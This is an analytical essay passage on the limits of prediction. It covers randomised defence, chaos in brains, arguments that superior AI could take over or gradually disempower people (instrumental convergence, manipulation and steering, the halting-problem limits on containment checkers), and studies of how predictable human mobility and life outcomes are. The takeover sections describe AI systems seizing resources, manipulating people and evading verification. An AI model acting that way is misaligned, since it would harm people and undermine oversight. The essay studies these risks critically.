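An attacker who knows q will choose the option with the larger expected loss for the defender. Both losses are 0.75 when q = 3/4. Any other value of q makes one of them higher, so 0.75 is the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee.

| Chance of guarding the valuable site | Loss if the attacker strikes it | Loss if the attacker strikes the other | Loss against an attacker who knows the odds |
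|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The randomiser therefore caps what the attacker can gain, however clever he is. The cap holds even if he knows the defender's whole strategy and every past choice, as long as he can't foresee the next draw or see where the guard is standing. But the defender has to randomise with the right odds, because one who tosses a fair coin does worse than one who is completely predictable.

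Randomising also doesn't eliminate the loss, because the defender still can't guard both sites. An attacker who strikes the valuable site at random one time in four can expect to gain 0.75 wherever the guard is. A defender who randomises will also sometimes lose 3, while a predictable one never loses more than 1. If losing the valuable site would be an irreparable disaster, he might sensibly stay predictable and accept the smaller loss.

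An avoider can do better by finding more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, American missile defences have a 75% chance of stopping an attack on a city if they are concentrated there. If the Soviet Union chooses at random between two cities, the defence succeeds with probability ½ × 75% = 37.5%. If it chooses among five, the probability falls to 15%. A predictor can likewise improve its chances by taking options away.

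People who try to randomise in their heads can get the frequencies right and still follow a pattern that an opponent can predict. Suppose the defender repeatedly guards the valuable site three times and then the other site once. An attacker who spots the pattern can always strike the unguarded site and take 1, 1, 1 and 3, for an average of 1.5. That is twice the loss from randomising properly, and more than the defender would lose by always guarding the valuable site.

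Scriven thought that people could fairly easily invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, but Aaronson's experience suggests otherwise. Aaronson wrote a program that had people press two keys in any order they liked and looked for simple patterns in their earlier choices. He says it regularly predicted the next key about 70% of the time, enough to win a net 40 coins in 100 plays of matching pennies. The test was informal, and he doesn't say how many people took it. Physical devices are much more reliable. For example, the defender could toss two coins out of the attacker's sight and guard the lesser site only when both come up heads.

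Lewis and Richardson noted that a randomiser can't rescue Scriven's thesis, since it makes a person trying to avoid prediction only as unpredictable as the device. That may be enough in practice. The larger drawback is that choosing at random makes sense only when being unpredictable matters more than choosing well. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to choose a surgeon just to keep the choice unpredictable.

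### Physical limits on predicting a brain

People might not need a coin if their brains are already unpredictable enough. Suppes (1985), in *Explaining the Unpredictable*, argued that much human behaviour is hard to predict because it is unstable, meaning that small causes can change the outcome. If someone balances a spoon on a knife edge and a passing truck shakes it off, nobody can say beforehand which way it will fall, although the fall is easy to explain afterwards. Suppes thought that Charles I's decision to take action against the Scots in 1639 was similar, because the king's affection for Scotland and his attachment to the church hierarchy were almost equally strong. This kind of unpredictability isn't unique to people and doesn't require a wish to avoid prediction.

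Suppes also gave a mathematical example of a ball that moves around a circle, with each move double the last. Any error in measuring its starting position also doubles with every move. An initial error of one billionth of the circle grows to the size of the whole circle after about 30 moves, and measuring the start a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten moves. If human decisions were unstable in this way, even an enormously better predictor could forecast them only a little further ahead.

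Suppes did not claim that the exact mathematics applied to Charles I, and he expected people with simple, settled intentions to be predictable. He also noted in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will* that no one can tell directly whether an unstable action was determined in advance. Instability also does little to protect people from being steered, since anyone who can give an unstable system a small push can decide which way it goes.

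Aaronson asks whether physics sets a firmer limit. No known principle of classical physics prevents a predictor from measuring a brain to any precision without disturbing it. In quantum mechanics, however, the no-cloning theorem rules out any procedure for copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state. If people's choices depend on microscopic quantum details that the brain amplifies, a scanner might be unable to collect those details without destroying what it was meant to predict.

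This would be a stronger kind of unpredictability than that of a coin toss. Ordinary quantum randomness still lets a predictor assign reliable probabilities, as with the tea drinker who picks coffee one time in ten. Aaronson means uncertainty to which nobody could assign reliable probabilities, and he traces it to unknowable details of the universe's initial state. He is sceptical of the idea and claims only that it is compatible with known physics and that evidence could refute it. The idea would be false if outside observers could predict brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator attached.

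Some people think neuroscience has already shown that human choices can be predicted. In experiments that Aaronson dates to the 1970s, Benjamin Libet detected electrical activity in the brain up to a second and a half before people flicked a finger. But he hadn't established how often the same activity occurred without a flick, so it was unclear how well it could predict one. Later researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. Aaronson replies that this is too low to settle the matter, and that his own program did better without a scanner. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but 60% accuracy is far below what would be needed to show that a brain is as predictable as a computer.

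Even if physics prevents anyone from copying a brain exactly, a useful predictor doesn't need a copy. Aaronson argues that a fully reliable one would, because a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. But people seldom choose that way, and the shopkeeper can forecast Friday's coffee from his till records. Aaronson says human decisions are obviously somewhat predictable, since otherwise advertisers and demagogues would have nothing to exploit. The no-cloning theorem might rule out a perfect predictor and still allow one that is right nine times in ten.

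## Why less capable humans might lose control, 1993 to 2026

A highly predictable person can still run her own life, so a machine that could predict her choices would not control her for that reason alone. Turing, Wiener and Good each made part of a case that more capable machines might end up in control. Later writers have tried to complete it. Some argue that machines would defeat people in a contest, others that people would gradually hand over control, and others that nobody can reliably check whether a program is safe.

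### Losing to a stronger player

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, revived Good's idea of an intelligence explosion under the name "technological singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, later turned the worry into an argument about strategy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People build AI systems that are much better than they are at planning and getting things done.
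2. Some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want.
3. The systems have, or can get, the means to act on those goals.
4. Skill decides the contest that follows.
5. So people lose, and the systems decide what happens.

People might expect to lose to a more capable AI without being able to say how. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with chess. A person playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can't foresee its moves, because she would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to do so. But she can easily foresee that it will win.

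This may seem odd, since the moves determine the result. Suppose she is 800 Elo points weaker than the program, which gives her an expected score of about 1%. She thinks it will make one of three moves, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. As far as she can tell from the board, these would leave her with expected scores of 50%, 40% and 30%. Her average is

0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 43%

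She would be foolish to bet on the 43%, which comes from her own reading of the board. If the program makes a move that looks harmless, she has probably missed something. The two players' past results, which give the 1% figure, are a much better guide.

No such results exist for a contest between people and a superintelligence, so the chess example can't show who would win. It also leaves out most of the argument's other premises. Like Samuel's checkers program, Stockfish can beat its owner without threatening him, because it has no goals beyond the board and no means of pursuing any.

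*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the usual reasons for thinking that future systems might have both the motive and the means to take control from humans. Developers may build goal-driven systems because they are useful, or training may produce them by accident. Systems with very different goals might all try to acquire money and technology, because these help with almost any goal, a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence. Ensuring that a system's goals respect human wellbeing is an unsolved technical problem. People may also give AI systems the means by assigning them important roles in the economy and the armed forces.

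An AI system could harm people without hating them. In Yudkowsky's example, it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. This assumes the system has a goal with almost no limits. For instance, a stock-trading system that has to make as much money as possible, by any method and over any period, could always use more resources. It would need very few if it only had to give advice on one trade within the next minute. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals with so few limits, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

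### Chaos and delay

Skill doesn't decide every contest. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that great intelligence adds little when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody could do it well. Many of the hard cases involve chaotic systems, such as Suppes's ball on a circle, where even much better measurements extend a forecast only a little. Weather simulations are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the place's past climate.

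A forecaster can sometimes still predict a chaotic system's averages, but in some systems these also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson report that individual neurons can behave chaotically, though it is unclear how much this affects the brain as a whole. They argue that if this chaos makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

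Readers of their post replied that control doesn't require long-range prediction. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they have found ways to handle whatever comes. Similarly, an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it.

Suppose, for example, that a steerer's error in predicting someone's state of mind doubles every day. An initial error of 0.1% of the possible range grows to more than 100% after ten days, which makes the forecast useless. But if the steerer measures again each day with the same precision and corrects course, the error never exceeds 0.2%.

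Chaos is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a plan that someone starts and then leaves alone than to a steerer who stays in regular contact. One reader suggested that if a weakly superintelligent system needed that contact, a retreat into nature might be enough to clear a person's mind of its influence. This would protect only people who realised they should leave and could do so. Other people can help by noticing small pushes and undoing them.

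Physical action also takes time, however fast an AI system thinks. A factory may take years to build, and nobody can find out what a drug does over six months in much less than six months. This delay seems to me a stronger objection to a sudden takeover than chaos, because it gives people time to respond.

In terms of Wiener's condition for correcting a machine, a system's need to build things lengthens the time until the harm is irreversible. But the delay helps only if people notice what is happening, and a system that could use existing factories, bank accounts and employees would have much less to build.

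### Trade, rivals and the use of force

The contest might never take place, because a system could have more to gain from trading with people. Bales notes that war is risky even for the likely winner, and that people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Let 1 stand for everything the system could gain. Let *p* be the chance that force succeeds, *c* the cost of using it, and *t* what the system could get by trade. If a failed attempt gains it nothing, force pays on average only when

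*p* − *c* > *t*

With *t* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, the system would need more than a 70% chance of success. A system with a modest goal, which 0.6 would fully satisfy, would have no reason to take the risk.

A growing capability gap weakens this protection. If force is 99% likely to succeed and the system loses only 0.01 by using it, trade has to offer the system more than 0.98 to be the better choice. By then, people may also have little to sell that the system couldn't produce more cheaply itself.

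People might do better in a world with many competing AI systems, since they could ally with some against others. But the systems may find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, who may have little to offer an ally. Bales also cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. If the same is true of AI, having many systems would give people more possible allies but make trade a weaker safeguard.

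### Whether powerful AI would disempower people

Bales argues that if AI systems became extremely powerful, whether people would have to lose power depends on the kind of power involved. A researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do many new things, and so do her patients. But if she gains illegitimate power over other people, they lose power. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect AI systems to seek the power to do things, but it takes a further argument to show that this would disempower humans.

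Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems illegitimately make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer has much influence over the direction of civilisation. People could suffer one without the others. For example, if AI systems took over the rest of the galaxy and left people the Earth, people might live very well but have almost no say in most of what happened.

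A system has reason to dominate people only if it is strong enough to control them but still needs their labour or is at risk from their interference. Bales calls this range of abilities the "Goldilocks zone". Systems might pass through this zone as they improve. It might also not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them or be at risk from them.

A superintelligence with no use for people could still endanger them, because a system with an unlimited goal might take the land and energy they live on. Bales concludes that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what goals AI systems will have and what people will let them do, and a larger capability gap doesn't settle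 either question.

### Handing over decisions

People could lose control without any contest, by giving more and more decisions to machines. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a wiki page from 2024, sets out the case in five steps:

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most of the decisions where competence matters.
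3. AI systems can often take other decisions too, because they are good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

In this argument, only the claim about manipulation depends on a contest between people and machines. The rest may not even require machines to make better decisions than people, since AI Impacts notes that being cheaper or faster could have the same effect. A company might replace a good adviser with a slightly worse program that costs a hundredth as much.

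AI Impacts lists only one counterargument, that people already use software far superior to them without losing power. A driver keeps control of a journey even if a route planner chooses every turn, because she chooses the destination, would notice if she reached the wrong town, and can ignore the planner's advice. Anyone arguing that people would lose control has to explain why they would no longer set the goals, judge the results or be able to step in.

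To illustrate the problem of judging the results, AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can hire anyone, but he can't tell from interviews and work trials which candidates are honest and which only seem honest. His legal powers are of little use if he doesn't know when to use them. Unlike the child, who has no adult allies, people might have allies, such as weaker AI systems that they have good reason to trust.

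### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition makes replacing people hard to resist, because a company or country that keeps slower human decision-makers may fall behind one that doesn't.

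Most people have money to buy coffee because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI does the work instead, a smaller share of that income will reach households, though people may not feel poorer at first. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 2,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers' total income doubles, from 60 units to 120, but they receive a tenth of their former share of the economy, so producers have less reason to cater to them.

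Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Rising wages wouldn't show that the danger had passed. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to provide education and extend political rights. A government that got most of its revenue from AI would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. If it also automated its police, it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing orders.

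The main evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and tend to depend less on their citizens' support. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so political rights can survive a large change in how a government is funded. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax offices, so we can't tell from its example whether those rights would survive if the state didn't need people for anything.

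The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers' communities tended to disappear too. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so this is weak evidence that culture could escape human influence.

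These institutions might not keep each other in check. If AI took people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Owning shares in the companies might not protect people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

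These replies show only that the safeguards could fail. Many states spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. Pensioners have votes, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Political power can therefore protect people whom the economy doesn't need. It is much less certain that it could protect a whole population in that position, and there is no historical case to learn from.

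Competition between AI systems might help people resist a takeover, but it makes gradual disempowerment more likely because it gives companies and states a reason to replace people quickly. Slow physical change helps only if people use the time to act together. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Limits that sacrifice more value create a stronger incentive to get around them.

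### Getting what one wants

Even an assistant that always follows its user's intentions might reduce her control over her life. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that people's intentions are partly shaped by their surroundings, which increasingly include AI systems. A system that tries to satisfy a user's intentions can succeed by finding out what she wants, or by changing it to something easier to provide.

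Her tastes could change even without any such pressure. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee equally. Her assistant suggests drinks in proportion to her current tastes, she accepts every suggestion, and each drink makes her like that drink a little more. Her tastes can be represented by a bag that starts with one tea token and one coffee token. The assistant draws a token at random, she has that drink, and the token goes back with another of the same kind. The chance that her first three drinks are all tea is

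1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

The bag then holds four tea tokens and one coffee token. It is equally likely to end up with four coffee tokens and one tea token. So half the time, three suggestions give her a strong preference she didn't start with, even though the assistant followed her tastes throughout.

Mitelut and colleagues ran more elaborate simulations, with truthful AI systems that didn't coerce anyone. They report that the systems could drastically change people's values even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations show that the effect is possible, but not how easily real people's values change. Habits also form without AI, and a person who has drifted into drinking tea can usually go back to coffee. The loss of control is more serious when she can't go back or the other options have disappeared.

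Mitelut and colleagues want developers to make preserving human agency a separate goal for AI systems. They also argue that AI systems, instead of people, will increasingly have to judge whether an interaction preserves that agency. This is a strange way to keep people from handing over too many decisions, since AI systems would then help decide which decisions people should keep.

They also suggest that a system might be said to pre-empt a person's agency once it predicts her choices with, for example, more than 30% accuracy. That threshold means little without a baseline, since a random guess about whether she will choose tea or coffee is right half the time and doesn't reduce her agency.

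### Programs that nobody can check

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue from mathematics that total containment is impossible. They start from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. They then show that a perfect safety checker would solve it:

1. Suppose there is a checker that can always tell whether a given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
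2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no such checker.

For example, T might look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To decide whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do for centuries.

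The proof so far concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking the system would then require checking every program it might run.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct way to defeat a checker. A program can contain a copy of the checker, run it on the program's own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies. This is another form of Scriven's avoider, and Lewis and Richardson's point applies here too. Every checker has some program that it can't judge correctly, but it doesn't follow that there is a program that no checker can judge correctly.

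*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, makes a similar reply. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers can often prove things about a particular program, especially if they designed it with that in mind. CSER adds that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. People with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but they choose what to calculate for reasons, and having this ability doesn't make them unpredictable in principle.

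Even writers who doubt that anyone could contain a powerful AI accept this limit on the proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) says containment is unlikely to succeed but that the result covers only arbitrary programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar result from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what programs do. It also argues from Gödel's work that any adequate system of proof will leave some truths about an AI's safety unprovable. But developers don't have to build an AI whose safety is one of those truths.

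Alfonseca and colleagues consider whether developers could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They argue that this works for tasks such as scheduling trains, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need too much freedom. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. In Pearson's (2016) Motherboard article on an early version of the work, Alfonseca likewise said he believed it would not be feasible to ensure that such an AI never caused harm.

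*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the preprint of the paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, uses busy beavers as its example of a hard problem. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify one. The preprint reported that the best known program with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others of that size appeared to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the known program was the best possible. Even tiny programs can take decades to understand, but people understood these without a general procedure.

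The theorem also rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake. A cautious checker could reject every program that it couldn't prove harmless within an hour. If its proofs and its definition of harm were sound, it would never let a harmful program through, though it would reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that some errors are unavoidable in practice, but those errors could all be unnecessary rejections. A checker that rejected nearly everything would still be of little use.

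The proof holds regardless of which side is more capable. A superintelligence couldn't build a perfect checker for all the programs that people write either, so the halting problem gives no special reason to think that the weaker side will lose control.

Melo and colleagues describe one way to build a system that is safe by design. They start with a model that always finishes its calculation and pass each output to a judge, a second program that decides whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. This avoids the need to test every possible input. An input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, and checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

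The guarantee can fail if the model is run repeatedly as an agent, because the agent may never finish and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps, which would ensure that the agent stops and make it possible in principle to check its behaviour as a whole.

Writing the judge is the harder problem. A judge that only checks whether an output lies between 0 and 1 is trivial to write, but one that checks a plan for running a city's power grid has to predict how the plan would affect residents. A large capability gap makes this more difficult, because people would have to write a judge that recognises harm in plans they may not understand themselves.

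## What records of behaviour can and cannot predict, 2010 to 2026

A machine can do little to predict people unless their behaviour has patterns it can find. Wiener looked for patterns in two test flights, and Shannon looked for them in his colleagues' coin games. By 2010 phone companies held records of the movements of millions of people, which they had collected for billing.

### Phone records and the 93% figure

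Song, Qu and colleagues studied three months of records from 50,000 phone users in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010). Each time someone used their phone, the phone company logged the nearest mast, which located the person to within an area of about three square kilometres. The researchers turned these logs into an hourly list of places for each person and asked how often the best possible method could correctly predict the next place on the list.

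They calculated a limit on such a method from the entropy of each person's list, without building the method itself. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Here it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone who knew all of a person's past movements would need to ask to find out where she is in the next hour. A person who chose at random among 64 places would have an entropy of six bits, because each question can halve the number of places left. The typical person in the records had about 0.8 bits, the same uncertainty as a random choice among 2^0.8 = 1.74 places.

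A theorem called Fano's inequality converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. If someone moves among N places with entropy S, no method can be right more often than p, where

S = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)
H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right. The other term is the uncertainty about where she is when it's wrong, assuming that she could equally well be in any of the other N − 1 places. Suppose she moves among 50 places and S is about 0.76. Then p is about 0.93, since

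H(0.93) + 0.07 × log₂ 49 = 0.37 + 0.39 = 0.76

Song and colleagues found that the upper limit on how often a phone user's location could be predicted correctly clustered around 93% and was never below 80%. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed within ten. A simple rule that guesses the place where a person is most often found at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, so on these records the best possible method would be right between 70% and 93% of the time. Northeastern University's press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), presented the upper limit for phone users' locations as a finding about human behaviour in general.

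The limit is also only an estimate, because the records gave no location for about 70% of a typical user's hours and Song and colleagues had to extrapolate. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) calls such records a rough approximation of people's movements and cites a later estimate that puts the limit at 88%. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), however, argues that the usual way of estimating entropy tends to overstate it when the records are short, which would make the true limit higher than the calculated one.

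A bigger problem is that the 93% mostly reflects people staying where they are. Suppose someone spends 16 hours a day at home and eight at work. Predicting each hour that she will be where she was an hour earlier would be right for 22 hours out of 24, or 92% of the time, and wrong every time she moved between the two.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used GPS traces from 604 people in Copenhagen, many of them students. They compared how predictable it is where a person will be in an hour with how predictable it is where she will go when she next moves.

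| What the predictor has to name | Simple rule | Rule's accuracy | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her location in the next hour | She stays put | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| The next place she goes | Her most frequent next stop from here | 39.8% | 71.1% |

The next place here only has to differ from the present one, so it may well be somewhere she has been many times. Places she has never visited are even harder to predict, because a method that relies on her history can't produce a place that isn't in it. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* reports that new places and places people visit only once are among the main limits on predicting individual movements.

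Which figure matters depends on what the predictor wants to know. The higher one applies to a burglar who wants to know whether a house will still be empty in an hour, and the lower one to a shopkeeper who wants to know where a customer will go next.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

How much someone saves in a year, or whether they change schools, matters more to most people than where they will be in an hour, and is much harder to predict. The largest early test was the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes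 at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grades and "grit", the household's material hardship and whether it faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by the share of variance they explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

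An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, even these scores make the predictions look better than they were. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

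Many of the best entries used complex machine learning, but they did only a little better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something similar. This simple model beat many of the teams. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades. This makes it unlikely that the predictions were poor simply because no team was skilled enough.

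The eviction question shows why Salganik and colleagues didn't just report the percentage of correct answers. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that 6% of the families in the training data faced eviction. A forecast that no family will be evicted is therefore right about 94% of the time, but it identifies none of the families who need help. Its R² would be slightly below zero.

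Poor prediction was not limited to those six outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

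Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height, and 0.53 for household income. For height, sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at age nine was enough to match the best complex model. Most of the highly predictable outcomes were things that tend to last, such as a marriage or a body type, so much of the success came from forecasting that things would stay as they were, as with people's movements.

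Cantrell and colleagues' study is a preprint, and they have so far used only half of the families, holding back the rest for a final check. They used standard methods, so newer ones may do better. Their scores were similar to those of the Challenge's winners on the outcomes both studies covered.

### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. They divided the error in any such prediction into two parts:

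expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose three children have identical records and end up with grades of 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 3, so the irreducible error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If a model predicts 2.5 for each of them, its learning error is 0.5² = 0.25, and its total error is 0.92. Records from many more families, or a better method of learning from them, could raise the prediction to 3, which would eliminate the learning error but leave the irreducible error at 0.67.

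"Irreducible" here means irreducible with a given set of records. If someone had recorded a fact that set the three children apart, a model could have given each a different prediction. The interviews revealed several such facts. At age nine, a girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest answer available, when asked about her mother in the survey. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average grade of 2.71, but she got 1.25. A better question might have revealed how bad the relationship was. Another girl, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother's life was in disorder. The survey could have included a question about neighbours, but covering everyone would have taken a great many such questions.

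Bella's father died unexpectedly some time after the survey at age nine. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. No question asked at that age could have recorded these events. Charles spent one term attending an online school from his basement, where he often played video games. The survey happened to ask about that term, when his grades averaged 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

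More computing power can reduce learning error, but it can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. Recording more facts can reduce irreducible error, but it can also increase learning error unless the number of families grows as well. Even if every variable in the Challenge had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Few families would be alike, so a model would have little data for learning what each new fact meant.

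Regular observation makes people easier to predict, as it does chaotic systems. A predictor that checked on Bella's family every month would have learned of her father's death soon after it happened. Lundberg and colleagues say predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception to their pessimism. The failure of six-year forecasts therefore gives people little protection against a system they talk to every day.

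### Whole populations and newer models

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers of more than six million people. The registers give the dates of events such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address. They treated each life as a sequence of these events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. They report that life2vec beat the best existing models by a wide margin at predicting outcomes ranging from early death to details of personality.

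A Dutch competition later compared this approach with others on the same task. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, describe how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could learn from register data on about four million people, while others had a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 987.

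Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model finds (its recall) with the share of its predicted births that really happen (its precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out went on to have one. Its F1 was 0.59.

| Method | Registers | Survey |
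|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have a child | – | 0.64 |
| life2vec, adapted to the task | 0.57 | – |
| Large language model, adapted to the task | 0.57 | – |
| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated limit set by chance | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

Both winning entries used collections of decision trees, a well-established method. The comparison between the columns favours the survey because a larger share of its members had children, which raises F1. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, still slightly above the register model's 0.59.

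A survey of about a thousand people could compete with the records of millions mainly because it asked whether they planned to have a child. Most of the survey models did worse than a simple model that used only this answer. Someone trying to avoid prediction can't easily falsify her tax records, but she can lie about her plans or refuse to discuss them.

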